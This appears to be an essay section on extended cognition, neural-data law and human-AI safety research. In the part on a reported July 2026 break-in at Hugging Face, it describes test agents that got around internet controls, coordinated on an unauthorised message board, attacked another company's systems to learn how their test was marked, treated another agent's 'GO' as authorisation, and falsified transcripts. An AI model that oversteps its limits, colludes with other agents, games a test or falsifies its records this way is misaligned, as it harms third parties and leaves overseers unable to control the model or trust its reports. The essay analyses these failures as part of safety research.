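Anyone who counts the assistant as part of the doctor should also consider what other people may do to it. Carter and Palermos argued in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016) that intentionally damaging someone's device can plausibly be a personal assault. They reasoned that intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental faculties is assault, and that a device can be such a part if it is properly integrated with her.

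They consider a device properly integrated when it and its user continuously affect each other. A stored list of phone numbers fails this test because the user only reads from it. In one of their examples, a hacker's program ruins two laptops. One is new, and the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit how he works. On their view, the hacker has damaged the first owner's property and assaulted the second owner.

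Carter and Palermos's most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born unable to see colours. A device fixed to his skull turns colours into sounds, and British officials let him wear it in his passport photograph. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask us to imagine that the officers had damaged only the device, so that its sounds no longer matched the colours. Calling this mere damage to property seems wrong. But the device is anchored in Harbisson's bone, so we might call it part of his body without accepting extended cognition, which makes the example less relevant to laptops.

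The first premise also needs more support than the law provides. Carter and Palermos cite a British precedent that bodily injury may include injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's mental and other faculties. The judges named the nervous system and the brain, and were surely not thinking of computers. Carter and Palermos acknowledge this objection but reply that the reasons for protecting those organs also apply to anything else that does the same job.

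Another objection is that people can replace a laptop and restore its files from a copy. Carter and Palermos answer that bionic limbs may also become replaceable, and that tearing one off would still be an assault. They add that if a person's settings and memories are stored online, an attack on the online account could be the assault. They could also have pointed out that causing temporary harm can be a serious offence, as when someone drugs another person's drink and the victim recovers by morning.

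Intention is a harder problem because the hacker in the example released one program and could not have known who had spent two years adjusting his laptop. If the same act is assault against one victim and vandalism against the other, the crime depends on facts that the hacker neither knew nor cared about. Courts would also have to examine how each victim used his computer before deciding which crime the hacker had committed.

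Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, doubts that the new label "extended assault" achieves anything. Ruiz Rivera argues that extended assault is either just a consequence of how we choose to use words or rests on the mistaken idea that the moral right against assault always protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. That idea does seem mistaken, because most novelists would rather be slapped, which is assault, than have the only copy of their novel burned, which is property damage.

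According to Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, Chalmers wrote in 2023 that if the extended mind thesis is right, stealing his smartphone is more like assault than theft. Chatterjee, in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, compares interference with such objects to battery or false imprisonment. Carter and Palermos are more cautious, concluding only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

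### Manipulation and neural data in the law of late 2026

No court has adopted the idea of extended assault, but some legislators have begun to protect people's minds in other ways. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use techniques people can't consciously perceive or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The ban applies if the technique noticeably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

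An assistant that lied to a patient to make her stop taking her heart medicine would clearly fall under the ban. The AI glasses that recommend a sponsor's wine would probably fall outside it, because buying an unwanted bottle of wine is not a significant harm. A system whose training accidentally made it favour football coaching over youth theatre is harder to classify, since nobody meant it to manipulate anyone. Gradual changes of opinion are among the more likely effects of using an assistant daily, and they are difficult to prove in court.

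Neural-data laws protect information that devices collect from the brain or nerves. *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* notes that Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect such data. In November 2025, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) calls it the first set of global standards for neural data. The recommendation can guide legislators but, unlike a treaty, does not bind governments.

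When Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*, five American states had passed neural-data laws: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's governor has since signed a sixth. The laws differ considerably. Californians can ask companies to show, correct or delete their neural data, according to The Record. Colorado's law covers biological data, including neural data, that a company uses or intends to use to identify people, as Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* explains. It might not cover data from a headband that tracks its wearer's mood without identifying her.

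From January 2027, a California law adopted on 30 September 2026 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotional states, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, which would matter little to a large company. The law allows such tools for safety, and this exception could be wide because employers who monitor brains now often do so to detect tiredness in jobs such as trucking and mining. Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have banned the sale of sensitive personal information, including neural data, calling it "a step too far".

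The United States has no federal law specifically about neural data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) says that only the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices applies nationally. It also cites a 2024 survey by the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for neural data laws. Of the 30 consumer neurotechnology companies surveyed, 29 appeared to place no meaningful limits on access to their customers' neural data.

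Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of new technology at the University of Pennsylvania, would rather such laws covered inferences about people's mental states, whatever data the inferences come from. She told McHugh (2026), in *Silicon Valley Wants to Put a Chip in Your Brain*, that neural data can't really reveal private thoughts at present, and that anything it does reveal can also be learned from other data. *Brain Data in Context* similarly concludes that, at least for now, brain data raises the same privacy concerns as genetic sequencing and online surveillance.

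The grants officer's case supports Wexler. A headband might show that she was tired on Tuesday, while her messages to the assistant show which applicants she distrusts, which trustee she finds difficult and how she talks herself into a decision. People with speech implants are a partial exception, because their brain signals can reveal whole sentences. But those are sentences they are trying to say, and few people have the implants.

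Neural data can also harm people even when it reveals very little. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* notes that mental privacy may be at risk if others make decisions about a person because they believe inferences from that person's brain data are justified. Jefferson Public Radio mentions reports that a Chinese power company sent workers home after warnings from sensors in their hats. A worker sent home loses the day's pay even if the sensor was wrong. This is a reason to regulate now how employers use brain data, but it applies equally to software that guesses a worker's mood from her typing.

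Some of the newest laws come closer to Wexler's position. California's ban on inferring employees' emotions applies whether or not the inference uses brain signals. Delaware's law treats an inference as sensitive if someone uses it to reveal a protected matter, such as a health condition, according to CoastTV's *Meyer signs two bills expanding data privacy protections in Delaware*. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, disagrees with Wexler about singling out neural data. She told McHugh that data about what people think and feel is the most intimate there is, and that legislators might agree on separate rules for it even while they disagree about privacy in general. Separate rules may be good politics, since a narrow law is easier to pass, but they leave the officer's messages covered only by the general rules.

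### Whether the law depends on where the mind ends

Neural-data laws cover data measured from the nervous system. California's workplace law, for instance, defines neural data as information from measuring the brain or nerves, and excludes anything inferred from other sources. If Otto wore a headband that measured his brain activity, its recordings would be neural data, but the address in his notebook would not, even if Clark and Chalmers are right that the notebook holds his belief. A legislator can support this definition without deciding whether Otto's mind includes the notebook, because people who disagree about that still agree on what belongs to his nervous system.

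Someone who accepts extended cognition may think that the line between person and device leaves part of the mind unprotected. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind*, Palermos argues that data in integrated devices may be mental data and deserve the same protection as the contents of the brain. *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, which discusses his later book, warns that this could mean treating thoughts and devices too much alike. This matters in practice because police with a warrant can search a suspect's diary but not his thoughts. If diaries had the same protection as thoughts, a murderer who wrote down his plan would be much harder to convict.

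The US Supreme Court took a position in between in *Riley v. California* (2014), which Carter and Palermos discuss. It ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, though they can search the person's pockets without one. Chief Justice John Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy". But the Court did not have to decide whether a phone is part of a person, because it could protect phones based on how much information they hold and how constantly people use them.

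The European ban on manipulation doesn't depend on the boundary either, since it applies to what a system does to people's decisions. Extended assault does depend on it, because a court could convict someone only after deciding that the device was part of the victim. If the grants officer worked in California, the law would soon bar her employer from using AI to collect her brain signals or guess her mood, except for safety. The same law would not stop her employer from reading the notes in which she had told her assistant what she really thought of each project.

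## Should safety work focus on the AI system or on the person and the system together?

Courts mostly deal with harm after it happens, while safety researchers try to prevent it and must first choose what to test and what to change. If the grants officer's assistant starts to favour projects whose results are easy to count, researchers could retrain the assistant. They could also study the officer and the assistant as one unit, find out why she no longer notices the bias, and change how the two work together.

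Most alignment research focuses on the AI system. Extended cognition seems to favour studying the person and the system together, since a test of the assistant alone would examine only part of the thinking that leads to a grant. But someone who rejects extended cognition could also want to test the pair, just as crash investigators study drivers and cars together without supposing that a car is part of its driver.

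### Mutual regulation as alignment

Gutoreva and colleagues argue that safety work should focus on the person and the AI system together. They claim that nobody can make AI safe by constraining it from outside, and that safety has to come from what they call cognitive co-regulation, in which a person and an AI system continually shape and limit each other's thinking.

Their main reason is that outside control assumes a controller whose aims do not depend on the system. A factory engineer can fence off a robot arm because the arm doesn't affect what she wants it to do. The officer's assistant does affect what the officer wants, because it chooses which applications she sees first, describes the options and prompts her to decide. If its bias gradually becomes hers, a researcher who checks whether the assistant does what its user wants will find that it does.

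They also think supervision fails when AI agents work through long tasks. Older approaches to automation tried to give a machine the right amount of independence and assumed that its supervisor could always take back control. But she may be unable to if working with the machine has changed how she thinks.

They want people to keep setting goals and making value judgements, while AI systems look for patterns and explore what would happen under different choices. A well-designed assistant would give reasons for its recommendations, say how uncertain it was, draw on varied sources and show where its information came from. It would also show the officer what it was focusing on and prompt her to check when the stakes were high.

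These are sensible suggestions, but they weaken the contrast with outside control, because a developer who makes an assistant show its sources has constrained it from outside. The regulation is also not very mutual, since a company can change the assistant for everyone at once, while the officer can change only her own habits. Gutoreva and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that people coordinate well even when they contribute unequally. That is true of an experienced pilot and a trainee, but no company can change the pilot's habits overnight, as it can change an assistant's behavior.

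They also propose measuring how closely a person and a system are coupled, for example by the mutual information between the person's decisions and the system's, or by how far her answers depart from its suggestions in comparable cases. Neither measure shows whether the coupling is healthy, because an officer who agrees with her AI assistant 95 per cent of the time may have stopped thinking for herself, or both may be right.

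Two other measures they discuss are more useful, because they separate how often she follows the assistant from whether she follows it in the right cases. Suppose she and the assistant disagree about 20 applications, and the assistant is right about 12. If she always follows it, she gets 12 right, and her 8 mistakes come from relying on it too often (reliance loss). If she follows it 12 times but picks those cases at random, she relies on it the right amount but gets only about 10 right (discrimination loss). In the second case, telling her to trust the assistant less would make her results worse, because she can't tell when it is wrong.

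Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that their claims about chatbots may not hold for AI agents. The second admission is awkward because they also cite agents when arguing that ordinary supervision no longer works.

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) makes an earlier, less sweeping proposal. It reviews more than 400 papers and criticises the common view of alignment as a fixed, one-way process of fitting AI to people. It keeps the usual work on AI systems as one half of alignment and adds a second half, which it calls aligning humans to AI. This means helping people to understand AI, criticise it, work with it and adapt to it.

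However, adapting can be good or bad. The officer might learn where her assistant tends to fail, or she might lower her standards until its letters seem good enough. Either change would help the two work together more smoothly.

Mathematical models of people and AI adapting to each other have a similar weakness. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) describes conditions under which the two settle into a stable state, meaning that small disturbances die away. But a bad arrangement could also be stable, such as an office in which the officer signs everything her assistant recommends. The paper's principle of making systems reversible by design is more helpful, because people could then leave such an arrangement.

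### Harm without a misaligned system

Even if every officer worked well with her assistant, the assistants could cause harm together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that aligning each part does not align the whole. A society could therefore suffer serious harm even if every AI system in it did what its user intended.

One of Großmann's examples is that people could always submit hundreds of applications or official comments, but few did because it took so much time and money. Suppose 2,000 charities now ask their assistants to apply to every suitable fund. Each application is honest, and each assistant does what its user wants. But the officer's fund, which used to receive 200 applications, now receives 2,000, and she has to let her own assistant reject most of them before she reads any. Testing the assistants individually would not reveal this problem.

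Feedback can make such effects grow. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues on software that sends police to places with more recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime there, so the software sends still more, even if every record is accurate.

Großmann also cites experiments with groups of AI agents. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents can conform to one another until the group holds the opposite of its members' default position. In another experiment, organisations of agents achieved business goals better than single agents did but followed ethical principles less well. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments may therefore show small faults in individual agents adding up, rather than aligned agents forming a misaligned group.

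A defender of alignment might say that a truly aligned assistant would consider what happens when 2,000 charities do the same thing. Großmann replies that the assistant would then have to predict how whole institutions will react, which is hardly feasible in an open society. He also warns against calling a system misaligned whenever its actions lead to something bad. Alignment would then prevent harm only by definition, because no system that had caused harm would be called aligned.

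That is a good reply, but it leaves him claiming less than his title suggests. He says alignment may not be sufficient and cites mathematical results showing that no general method can certify it in every situation, but he still values it as a way to reduce risk. He wants developers and institutions to monitor AI's effects on society after its release, prepare to recover from harm, and keep the people who deploy agents identifiable and accountable.

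### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No user was thinking alongside them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were being tested on their ability to attack software, under weaker safeguards than the company's public products have, and they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

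METR, an organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

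Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked. They wrongly believed that a marker would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

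The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One paused because it concluded that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part.

Both accounts have limits. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

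The incident involved no user, so mutual regulation between a user and an AI system could not have helped, and the agents could not have weakened anyone's judgement by sharing in that person's thinking. The incident is therefore strong evidence against the claim that safety must always come from the person and the system together.

Gutoreva and colleagues could reply that OpenAI had tried to constrain its agents from outside and failed. But during these tests OpenAI had left out other outside constraints, such as the software that monitors agents' reasoning. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT.

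The claim about monitoring deserves some caution. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against new kinds of misconduct. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined. These were small and obvious tests, but the falsification is a reason not to rely on a single record.

Requiring the agents to get an engineer's permission before accessing another company's systems could also have helped, since the engineer would presumably have refused. But this requirement works only if the agents reliably ask or other software forces them to, and researchers can test both conditions without studying the engineer.

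People at OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not know about the board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI now has clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. So part of the fault lay in a larger system of agents, engineers and managers, but the need for important warnings to reach the person in charge is clear without a theory of extended minds.

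People's reading speed limits how much they can check by themselves. The agents sent their 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. A single alarming message might have been enough to alert someone, but software would probably have had to find it.

The agents regulated one another by assigning work, asking each other to hold back and vetoing some proposals. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to request access, another told it not to. But this regulation mostly helped the agents organise their cheating. Mutual limits do not make a group safe when most of its members are pursuing a bad aim.

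This partly supports Großmann. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. But the agents were not aligned to begin with, since OpenAI found that an earlier training run had reinforced complex cheating.

### Testing an AI system and testing people who have it

A developer can test what an AI system can do by giving it hundreds of exam questions in an afternoon. An uplift trial, which measures what the system adds to people's abilities, takes much longer. Researchers give some people AI and others only ordinary resources, then compare what the two groups achieve.

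The difference matters for biology, where people fear that language models could help untrained users develop dangerous organisms. The best models already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. But these tests don't show whether a beginner would ask the right questions or could follow the answers in a lab.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to do laboratory work with mid-2025 language models or with the internet only. The work involved skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and many had ten participants or fewer.

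Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 per cent).

The trial is good evidence that a model can do very well on written tests without making beginners competent in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. We calculate that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7, which would double the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, and about 10,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point.

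A rise of one percentage point could still matter. Großmann observes that a modest improvement may let someone do what was previously just out of reach. If 1,000 people were trying to make something dangerous, a one-point rise in their success rate would mean ten more succeeded.

The result may not hold for later models. By October 2026, the models in the trial were more than a year old. A newer model might be better at detecting when a beginner has misunderstood a step, or might plan the whole job for her. But if most beginners failed because of clumsy handling, a better model might help little. Only another trial could settle this, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The result also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who may know better what to ask.

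Uplift trials will always lag behind the newest models, because developers can release models faster than researchers can recruit and train people. Tests of the system alone are quick enough to run before a release. A developer could use these tests as an early warning and run regular trials with people to learn how much a given test score matters. A single trial is not enough because it covers only one generation of models.

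An uplift trial would not have revealed the danger that appeared in July, when the agents acted without people. Testing one agent at a time could have missed it too, because a lone agent has no other agent to post "GO". Neither method would show whether the grants officer can still read a budget after two years of working with her assistant.

### Matching the unit to the danger

The most informative unit to test depends on the danger:

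| Danger | What to test | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent goes beyond its task | The AI system with its usual tools, including on impossible tasks | Training it to stop or ask, isolating it, monitoring it |
| Agents lead one another into misconduct | A group of agents | Limiting contact between them, training them to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| AI gives a novice a dangerous skill | Novices with AI and novices without it | Making the system refuse, restricting who can use it |
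| A user loses a skill or unknowingly adopts a view | The user over months, with AI and without it | Showing sources, practising without AI, checking random cases |
| AI overwhelms an institution or makes it need people less | The institution over years | Limiting automated submissions, keeping people accountable, monitoring effects |

Studying the person and the system together can reveal a danger that is sometimes best addressed by changing only one of them. Researchers can learn whether AI helps novices do something dangerous only by studying novices, but no one can persuade every malicious novice to use AI responsibly, so the developer has to change the system or restrict access to it. If the officer is losing her skill at reading budgets, the charity can have her read some on her own and leave the assistant unchanged.

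The last row, which includes gradual disempowerment, is the hardest to test because researchers can't randomly assign AI to some societies and not others. They could still compare grant-making funds that introduce automated screening at different times, looking at who receives grants and whether rejected applicants can get a decision changed.

For some dangers, researchers need to test the system and the person together. Suppose the officer's agent must ask her before it makes an unusual payment. In separate tests, the agent asks in 95 per cent of dangerous cases, and well-rested officers refuse 90 per cent of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the arrangement would stop about 86 per cent of dangerous payments.

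But the agent may also ask about 200 harmless payments a day. If the officer gets used to approving them and refuses only 40 per cent of the dangerous ones she is asked about, the arrangement stops 38 per cent of all dangerous payments. Training the agent to ask more often could lower that figure. To find out, the charity could slip a few fake dangerous requests into her ordinary working day and count how many she approves, with the bank ready to block the payments.
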